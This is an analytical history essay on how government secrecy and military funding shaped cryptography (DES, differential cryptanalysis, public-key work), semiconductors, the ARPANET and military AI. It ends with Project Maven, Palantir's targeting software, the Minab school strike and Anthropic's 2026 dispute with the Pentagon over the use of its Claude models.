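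At a workshop in August 1976, specialists tried to estimate the cost of a machine that would test every key. Bureau officials said their existing equipment would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take anywhere from six months to ten years to run through the keys. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. A second workshop examined the mathematics and found the cipher sound, but some participants objected that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM answered that the NSA had asked it not to. (Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), who wrote up this meeting for the bureau, date it to September 1976; Senate staff put it a year later.)

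The NSA had overseers by this time, and one of them, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, looked into the complaints. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere, read more than 200 pages of documents and wrote a classified study. The committee made public only a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which cleared the NSA of tampering and found that IBM had designed the cipher and made the decisions. The summary also reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the cipher's central tables. The staff declined to settle the scientific argument over key length, but said most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

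The finding on the key was true but incomplete. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), drawing on an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, reports that the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the charge that the agency weakened the standard "totally false". He has since said that the aim was a cipher strong enough against competitors, but not against a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort.

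In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. The machine came later and cost far less than the scientist with the $72 million estimate had predicted. DES was by then past the ten years that the Senate's experts had in mind, but banks still relied on it, and it remained a federal standard until 2005.

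### Differential cryptanalysis and the missing trap door

The suspicion of a trap door centered on eight small tables called S-boxes. DES scrambles 64 bits of message at a time in 16 rounds, and in each round every S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that is not linear arithmetic, so its security depends on them. The numbers in them looked arbitrary, and nobody would explain how they were chosen.

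The explanation involved an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker can make a machine encrypt messages of his choice but cannot see its key, and he works with pairs of messages. Before each S-box, DES combines message bits with key bits by "exclusive or", an operation that gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. It uses the same key bits for both messages in a pair, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, and he learns how the two inputs to the S-box differ without knowing either input.

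Next the attacker looks for an S-box that turns a given input difference into one output difference unusually often. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box differ by the pattern 110100. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would turn up for two of those pairs, but one turns up for eight. The attacker links likely steps like this one through the rounds. When an encrypted pair comes out with the difference he predicted, he can infer something about the key.

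Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked on the attack from 1988. Shamir demonstrated it on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing the technique. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on another cipher, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. Full DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and Coppersmith (1994) explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He had been on the IBM team, which had known the attack by 1974 as the "T attack" and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that no input difference could produce the same output difference for more than eight of its 32 pairs. Other rules forced a difference in one S-box to spread to more S-boxes in neighboring rounds.

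Under these rules, the best pattern available to an attacker survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to survive about twelve rounds, or six pairs, so its overall chance is roughly 1 in 160 trillion (234 to the sixth power). That figure matches Biham and Shamir's estimate of how many chosen messages the attack needs. The target's own machine would have to encrypt all of them, which amounts to more than a million gigabytes of text.

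IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its advantage. Coppersmith was defending his own work, as he acknowledges, but outsiders could check most of what he wrote. The tables had been public since the 1970s, and two researchers with no stake in DES had devised the measure of their strength. His paper can't rule out some other hidden weakness, and he pointed to one gap himself. Mitsuru Matsui had just found a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, and as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used the rule that would have resisted it best. This suggests that IBM, at least, did not know about linear cryptanalysis.

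The critics were right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes. Senate staff had judged the S-boxes correctly in 1978, but the public could not verify that judgment for more than a decade.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public keys are possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
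| Key exchange by powers | January 1974 (first version), August 1976 (simple version) | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months, or 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | about 16 years |

GCHQ's lead on the key exchange depends on which of Williamson's papers one counts from. Even the later date understates the lead, because Ellis says Williamson had thought of the simple version long before he wrote it up. These figures count the time until the public had the capability. The public did not learn that GCHQ had been first until nearly 28 years after Ellis's report.

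The first three rows describe three colleagues and one line of work, so they are closer to one case than to three, and the apparent shrinking of the lead across them is weak evidence of a trend. The fourth secret dates from the same period as the second and third and lasted about five times as long. The table also includes only secrets that have come out, which would make recent leads look short even if nothing had changed. A secret from 1990 could appear in a table drawn up in 1997 only if it had lasted seven years or less. The start dates may be wrong too. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin suspects that the NSA invented public-key cryptography earlier for the locks on nuclear weapons, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. His evidence is mostly one word, "deter", in a partly declassified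 memo.

### Attempts to restrain public research

In July 1977, on Inman's first day as director, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate staff later concluded that he had acted on his own.

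Hellman, who was due to present work with two students, asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you." Hellman gave the talks himself while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

The government did have one tool that worked on private inventors, a 1951 law that let the Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. In the spring of 1978, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order under which he could go to prison for two years if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order included no reasons, end date or instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar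 order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

Research grants gave the NSA a less visible way to influence cryptography. The National Science Foundation agreed to let it review proposals in the field but refused to accept objections without reasons. The foundation agreed because it considered the NSA the only part of government with real competence in cryptography, so the only available judge had a stake in the outcome. Dependence on the NSA's expertise continued decades later, when intruders broke into Google's systems and the company turned to the agency for help. Landau (2015), in *Under the Radar*, defends that choice on the ground of expertise. Reviewing proposals did not stop RSA, however, because Rivest's application was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to the internal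 history.

Inman first wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance in Congress. He settled for a voluntary scheme, which a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended in 1981. Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA could suggest changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two of whom the NSA's director would appoint. Nobody had to take part or comply. (The NSA was again reduced to asking in 2026, when it reportedly wanted AI companies to pause their research on cryptography.)

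Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He objected that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and both cases ended in agreement. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and under voluntary rules it had no way to prevent that. The scheme lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

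The NSA argued that publication could lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency couldn't break, or to notice weaknesses in the ones they had. It argued that American codes were at risk too, because the government kept equipment for decades. Some machines from soon after the Second World War were still in service in 1982, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

The academics argued that people outside government now needed codes too. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer that secrecy had served the Allies well in the war, but that businesses and citizens were now putting their affairs on computers, and that weak commercial codes were themselves a threat to national security. He had tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid.

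Hellman's argument has held up better than the NSA's. Inman later said that foreign demand for strong ciphers grew much more slowly than he had feared, and that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how soon the new systems could protect American companies. But the damage may have been small partly because people used the new tools badly or not at all, which the NSA could not have counted on in 1977. Hellman still thinks publishing was mostly right, but he came to regret how he made the decision. He says he listened to his ego and found the reasons afterwards.

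### Export controls in the 1990s

Meyer's legal theory returned in the form of limits on software exports. US law still classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys for an attacker to try. Companies disliked making two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption many Americans used.

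In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that put RSA on personal computers, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

Others sued the government. The engineer Phil Karn asked to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not a floppy disk with the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge refused to overrule it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written. In 1996 another federal judge held in his case that source code is speech and that the licensing rules restrained it unconstitutionally. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and in January 2000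 the government relaxed most of the rules. As in the *Progressive* case, the government backed down before the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could restrain such publication.

### The five questions

| Question | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis and DES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knew first, and for how long? | GCHQ, for about three to six years | IBM and the NSA, for about 16 years |
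| Who was told, and by what duty? | The NSA had GCHQ's work by 1976. Nobody had a duty to tell the public. | Senate staff could question the NSA as its overseers. Their public summary does not mention the attack. |
| Who could intervene? | GCHQ could have published at any time. US officials could threaten academics, but had no law that clearly let them stop a paper. | The standards bureau could have insisted on a longer key, but it relied on the NSA for advice. |
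| What could outsiders verify? | Nothing before 1997. Since then they can check the mathematics fully and the dates in part. | The length of the key at once, and the purpose of the S-boxes only after they had found the attack themselves. |
| How did it become public? | Academics found it independently, and GCHQ released its papers two decades later. | Academics found it independently, and Coppersmith then confirmed that IBM had known. |

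## Integrated circuits and the ARPANET: military money without secrecy

Military money doesn't always bring secrecy. The governments that paid for the atomic bomb and for GCHQ's work on ciphers kept them secret. But the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made in the early 1960s, and a Pentagon agency paid for the ARPANET, and anyone interested could read about both.

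An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit in a single piece of semiconductor such as silicon. Before chips, workers wired together separate transistors, the small switches and amplifiers that had begun to replace vacuum tubes, and the equipment could fail at any joint.

### The inventors used company money

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 without government funding. Its managers worried that the military would classify the device and keep it off the civilian market. *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the chip industry (Slomovic, 1988), reports that they told the military only a week before the public announcement. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes a private demonstration in June 1948, which Bell held partly to find out whether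 military researchers would insist on secrecy. The researchers did not, but William Shockley, one of the inventors, still took an Army scientist aside to ask whether an Army-funded group at Purdue University had already found the same effect and had it classified top secret. The group had not found it, though it was probably only six months behind.

The armed services then helped to spread the technology. In September 1951, Bell held a symposium on transistors for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. AT&T had its own reason to share, because the Justice Department was suing it for monopoly. After the settlement in 1956, AT&T licensed its transistor patents to anyone who wanted them at nominal rates.

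During the 1950s, each military service funded its own approach to shrinking electronics. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", the Navy tried thin films, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit came from none of these programs. On August 28, 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, working with company money, demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts. Two weeks later he demonstrated one with all its parts on a single bar of germanium. The company announced the invention on March 6, 1959.

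Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built his circuits by hand. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw that his firm's planar process, which mass-produced transistors on flat silicon, could also make whole circuits, and he applied for a patent in July 1959. The two firms fought over the patents for years.

Kilby knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize, since Texas Instruments bore the risk of the research and the government would pay only if the product met its needs. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects. She also lists a study from the same year, for a Pentagon-funded institute, that gives the Air Force enormous credit. The Air Force does deserve credit for giving Texas Instruments $1.15 million after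 the invention to develop working silicon circuits.

### How a guaranteed buyer brought the price down

Private customers were skeptical at first. IBM, the semiconductor firms' largest private customer, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Apollo was the largest customer until Minuteman overtook it in about 1965. That year the missile program was buying $16 million worth of circuits, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965).

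The economist John Tilton compiled the standard figures in 1971.

| Year | US sales ($ millions) | Government share | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

The shares for the first three years are Tilton's estimates, and "government" includes NASA and other civilian agencies. Mowery reprints a different series that puts the government's share at only 55% in 1965. Electronics World put the average price in 1963 at $20, well below Tilton's figure. All of these sources show the same trend.

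Government orders lowered the price of chips. The government paid high prices for the first ones, which gave firms a reason to build production lines. The firms then got better at making chips, mainly by ruining fewer of them. In typical figures from the 1970s that Slomovic reprints, about 9% of chips of a new type survived every stage of manufacture and testing, compared with 26% of a mature type. A maker pays to process a whole silicon wafer whether or not the chips on it work, so this improvement alone cuts the wafer cost of each working chip by about two-thirds. Once chips were cheap enough, computer makers and other private firms started buying them, and their orders pushed costs down further.

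Tilton found that production costs fell by 20 to 30% each time cumulative output doubled. His price series fits this well. Dividing sales by average price gives about 80,000 circuits sold in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between eleven and twelve times over those years, and the price fell by about 23% per doubling.

Government purchases rose every year over this period, from $4 million to $115 million. The government's share fell only because private purchases grew faster, from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Private customers bought most of the later output, so they deserve much of the credit for the later price cuts. Slomovic thinks government support may have brought the industry into existence only a few years sooner than the market would have.

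Military purchasing rules also spread knowledge between competitors. The Pentagon didn't want a missile to depend on one factory, so it required a "second source", another American firm that could make an identical part. To comply, companies gave rivals their designs and enough manufacturing detail to copy the product. By contrast, General Groves's compartmentalization of the bomb project had kept its engineers from discussing their work with each other.

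### Why ARPA let universities publish the network

The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By the mid-1960s its computing office was paying for expensive computers at universities across the country. Robert Taylor, who ran the office, had three terminals in his room, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. In 1966 he got money for a network that would let researchers share the machines.

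The ARPANET used packet switching. A computer cuts a message into small blocks, labels each with its destination and passes them from machine to machine. The receiving computer puts them back in order. Paul Baran of RAND had worked out a version for military communications that could survive a nuclear attack. He published most of it in 1964, partly because he thought Americans would be safer if the Soviet Union had reliable communications too. Donald Davies, at a civilian government laboratory in Britain, had the same idea independently in 1965.

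ARPA had practical reasons for openness. An engineering firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), built the small computers that passed the packets along, but the universities had machines of different makes, and each needed the full specifications to write software connecting its own. Graduate students without security clearances did much of this work. ARPA also had little to protect, since a network for sharing university computers revealed no weapon design or code.

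In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, sent the first of a series of notes called Requests for Comments. He and his fellow students half expected an official to arrive and take charge, and they chose a modest title to avoid offending anyone. A note could be a single sentence long, and the rules encouraged authors to be "timely rather than polished". The internet's technical standards still appear in the series.

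People who read the specifications could also change how the network worked. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson of BBN, on his own initiative, wrote a program for sending mail between computers. Within about two years, mail made up most of the traffic. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for joining separate networks that drew partly on CYCLADES, a French network. The ARPANET switched to their method in 1983, and the internet still runs on it.

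The openness had limits. Anyone could read the notes, but only sites that ARPA approved could connect, so most computer science departments without defense contracts were shut out until the National Science Foundation began paying for a network for them in 1981. Outsiders also couldn't see what users sent. In 1975 NBC News reported that the Army had promised to destroy its files on American protesters but had used the ARPANET to move them. The Pentagon denied it, and senators held hearings, but the published specifications couldn't show whether the report was true. Cerf has said that in the mid-1970s he also worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet, but couldn't share that work with colleagues on the open version because it was classified. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its own operational traffic to a separate network.

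### Artificial intelligence on defense grants

The Rockefeller Foundation, not the military, paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. From 1963 ARPA became the field's main American funder, with large grants to groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers mostly published what they found. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), for example, ARPA paid for Shakey, a robot that planned its own route around a room. In 1968 its designers published A*, a method for finding the shortest path that programmers still use in video games and route planning.

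Because the research was public, Congress could object to it, whereas legislators in 1944 had funded the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function. It loosened the rule a year later, but ARPA moved toward projects with a clearer military use.

DARPA's largest early AI program was Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA wanted a vehicle that drove itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It published the plan at the start, so critics could argue with the program's actual goals. Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET's packet switches, soon wrote a detailed critique with two colleagues, warning against trusting such software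 with decisions in war. They had no power to stop the program. The vehicle drove slowly along a test road near Denver before DARPA dropped it, and the program never produced the general machine intelligence it had promised.

A later DARPA program led to a product that millions of people used. From 2003 the agency paid SRI to lead CALO, a project in which some 300 researchers tried to build an office assistant that learned from its user. SRI formed a company, Siri, to develop the idea for consumers. Siri released a phone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later.

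### The military chip program that fell behind

The military's share of US semiconductor sales fell from about half in 1960 to 10% in 1979. Manufacturers designed chips for the larger commercial market. Military orders were awkward because the armed services wanted parts that worked in extreme temperatures and under radiation, and they wanted those parts to remain available for as long as a weapon stayed in service.

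The Defense Department responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program (VHSIC), which ran through the 1980s. Mowery says the department planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years and ended up spending nearly $900 million over ten. The program used up virtually all of the department's research money for silicon chips, according to its Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992).

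This time the military did restrict the results, because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips. It applied export controls, limited what contractors could publish and kept the power to classify the work. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, citing the restrictions. The participating contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to civilians while keeping the technology from rivals, but the Pentagon wanted to share it with other defense contractors and keep it off the open market.

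Slomovic reports that the first VHSIC chips met their technical goals. But in 1988 only one weapon, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them, because program managers didn't want to risk new and expensive parts. By then Intel was preparing its 80486 processor, with more than a million transistors, for ordinary computers. Mowery judges that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) also finds that the program produced no major advances, but credits it with pushing chipmakers toward long-term research.

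Even an entirely open VHSIC would probably have struggled. The restrictions did drive away two of the best firms, and the military had done very well without secrecy twenty years earlier. But since then it had gone from being almost the whole market to a small part of it, and its purchasing had become slower and more cautious.

### Perry's instruction of 1994

William Perry co-chaired the Pentagon advisory study *Use of Commercial Components in Military Equipment* (Defense Science Board, 1989) and later put the idea into practice as Secretary of Defense. According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), he said the Pentagon could not afford "a separate defense industrial sector" and was missing out on technical advances.

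Perry's memorandum of June 29, 1994, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), concerned the documents that tell a supplier what to make. It was not strictly an order to buy commercial components, though people often describe it that way. Buyers of new systems had to state the performance they needed without dictating the design. If that was impractical, they had to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. Equipment already in the inventory was exempt. According to the National Academies, many readers took the memorandum as an order to rescind military-only standards. GAO's *Acquisition Reform*, published that October, noted that Perry needed no new law to make these changes.

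Under the heading "Reducing Oversight", Perry also told the services to cut back on government testing and inspection during development and production, and to rely more on manufacturers' process controls and industry standards. This was a reasonable trade-off for chips, because the Pentagon could test finished parts and other customers would find faults too. But officials would see less of how suppliers made their products, which matters more when a product's failures are hard to find by testing.

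### Did capabilities appear first in defense?

The claim that powerful technologies used to appear first in defense is partly right, and the electronic computer is the best example. The Army paid for ENIAC, generally considered the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States, to calculate firing tables for artillery. But in October 1945 the Army's ballistics laboratory was already planning to declassify the machine's workings as soon as it ran successfully, and the Army showed it to the press the following February.

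The claim is false for the transistor and the integrated circuit, which companies invented with their own money. It is half true for the ARPANET, because a defense agency paid for the network but a civilian laboratory in Britain had independently come up with its central idea. It is true for early purchases of chips if "defense" is defined broadly enough to include NASA, a civilian agency that was the biggest customer for a while.

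The US military and NASA were often willing to pay for electronics and computing before there was a commercial market. This gave the military influence over what firms and universities worked on, though that influence shrank as civilian demand grew. The funding did not usually give the military secret knowledge of a capability that nobody else had. However, this conclusion rests on cases that became public. The NSA and the military code-breaking agencies that preceded it were buying specially built computers from 1950, and some of their work with these machines may have been well ahead of anything publicly known.

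### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who knew first, and for how long?** Texas Instruments knew about the integrated circuit for about six months before it told the public. The ARPANET had almost no lead time, because its designers published as they went.
2. **Who was told, and by what duty?** Texas Instruments had built its circuit without government money and owed the Pentagon no report on it. ARPA knew about the network because it was paying for it.
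3. **Who could intervene?** ARPA could stop paying for the network at any time, and Congress did restrict defense research in 1969. In the early 1960s the government could also have held back the chip industry by not buying, since it had few other customers.
4. **What could outsiders verify?** A competitor could buy a commercial chip and take it apart. Anyone could check the ARPANET's design, but not what the Army sent over it.
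5. **How did it become public?** Texas Instruments announced its invention, and the network's builders circulated their notes and published papers.

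## Project Maven: commercial machine learning enters the military

By the 2010s, companies were developing the best artificial intelligence for customers other than the American military, much as they had with chips in the 1980s. The most important new method was machine learning. A programmer gives the software thousands of pictures that people have labeled, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for recognizing a truck. Google and a few other companies had the engineers, computers and pictures to do this well, because their own products depended on it. The Pentagon had to get the technology by spin-in, from firms whose staff mostly didn't think of themselves as working for the military.

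### Why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley

In November 2014 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a search for new military advantages. His deputy, Robert Work, developed this effort into the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's larger numbers. In the 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army, and from the 1970s on guided weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China and Russia had guided weapons of their own. Work hoped AI would provide the next advantage, mainly by helping people to understand a battle and decide faster than their opponents.

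In 2015, Ash Carter, who succeeded Hagel, opened an office near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, looks for commercial technology the armed forces can use. It uses contract rules that avoid much of the usual procurement process, so a company new to defense work can sign a deal in months instead of years.

### What Maven was set up to do

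Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, wanted software to do part of this work. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covers a speech he gave that year, explains that adding another 1,000 analysts was not feasible.

Work founded the project on April 26, 2017, with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), was to provide software that could detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst. The team had to organize people to label the video, build or buy the algorithms, find enough computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day rounds. The project began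 with 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense news report.

The team had only six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and $70 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* reports that Shanahan described the project's progress to more than 300 people from industry and academia in October 2017. Intelligence staff were soon using the software against ISIS, a stage most defense programs take years or decades to reach.

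Work gave nobody outside the department a part in supervising Maven, although the project was not secret in the way the atomic bomb had been. The undersecretary for intelligence oversaw it, and Shanahan, who directed it, worked in the undersecretary's office. A steering group also provided "oversight", but its members came from that office, the Joint Staff, the armed services, the department's lawyers and any other part of the department that the undersecretary approved. Work received monthly updates.

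### Google's contract and the protest of 2018

Google joined Maven as a subcontractor in September 2017 without announcing it. Its engineers helped the Pentagon use TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, to pick out objects in drone video. Employees argued about the contract on internal mailing lists, and the technology site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

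Many employees did not accept the distinction, because a commander can use the location of a vehicle to bomb it. In April The New York Times published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that more than 3,000 employees had signed. It opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The employees asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but Gizmodo later obtained emails in which Google's sales staff expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

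On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though Google would still work with the military in other areas. Google dropped both pledges in February 2025.

Work, who had since left the Pentagon, objected that Google had an AI research center in China while refusing to help its own country's military. Supporters of Maven also argued that better recognition could save lives, including the lives of civilians a tired analyst might mistake for fighters. That is plausible, but it depends on two things Google's employees could not check, which are how accurate the software is and what commanders do with the time it saves.

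The protest showed that employees can act as overseers when they know what their company is doing and are hard to replace. The Pentagon lost a supplier as a result, but the program continued.

### From drone video to targeting with Palantir

Palantir, a data-analysis company that the CIA's investment fund backed early on, took over much of the work. Its product, the Maven Smart System, puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. The software suggests possible targets, and an officer can choose one, match it with a weapon and submit the plan for approval. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

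In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported the same year that the corps's soldiers recognized a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's users had to catch its mistakes at this basic task. According to *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits the system with supporting American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

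That November, Palantir agreed to offer its government customers Claude, a family of large language models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. These models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can summarize reports, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Millions of people use them for ordinary work. Maven, which had begun with software built for one military job, could now also use a general-purpose commercial model.

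### The war on Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. That pace left little time to recheck a doubtful target. But the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people work on targets at once and planners may have chosen many of them long before the war.

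One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its own findings, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

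Palantir and the officials could both be right. If a database still listed the building under a former use, the software could have worked as designed and still passed the error on faster than people could correct it. To find out, an investigator would need the Pentagon's records of what data the system held, what it displayed, who approved the strike and how long they took.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His first statement describes how the system is supposed to work, but Anthropic can see so little of its military customers' work that he had no obvious way to check whether it had worked that way in Minab.

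### How a supplier loses sight of its own product

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin examined the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the department and its cloud providers test it before use. From then on Anthropic cannot change the model, turn it off or see what users ask it. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, which Anthropic also cannot see.

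Anthropic's rules for military users are therefore promises in a contract. The company has no technical means of enforcing them, and it would not normally learn if somebody broke them. Outsiders can test the commercial Claude, but they do not see the military version or the secret information that goes into it.

After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, an Anthropic executive raised questions with a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court ruling. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Even so, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the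 company might disable its software, and the department used the episode as a reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk. After this case, other suppliers may hesitate to ask how customers use their products, even when they have no other way to find out.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The relationship between Anthropic and the department went well until 2026. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for military customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

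In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense had begun to call itself, asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on killing without human supervision and on mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could piece together scattered data about millions of people.

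On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply it. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

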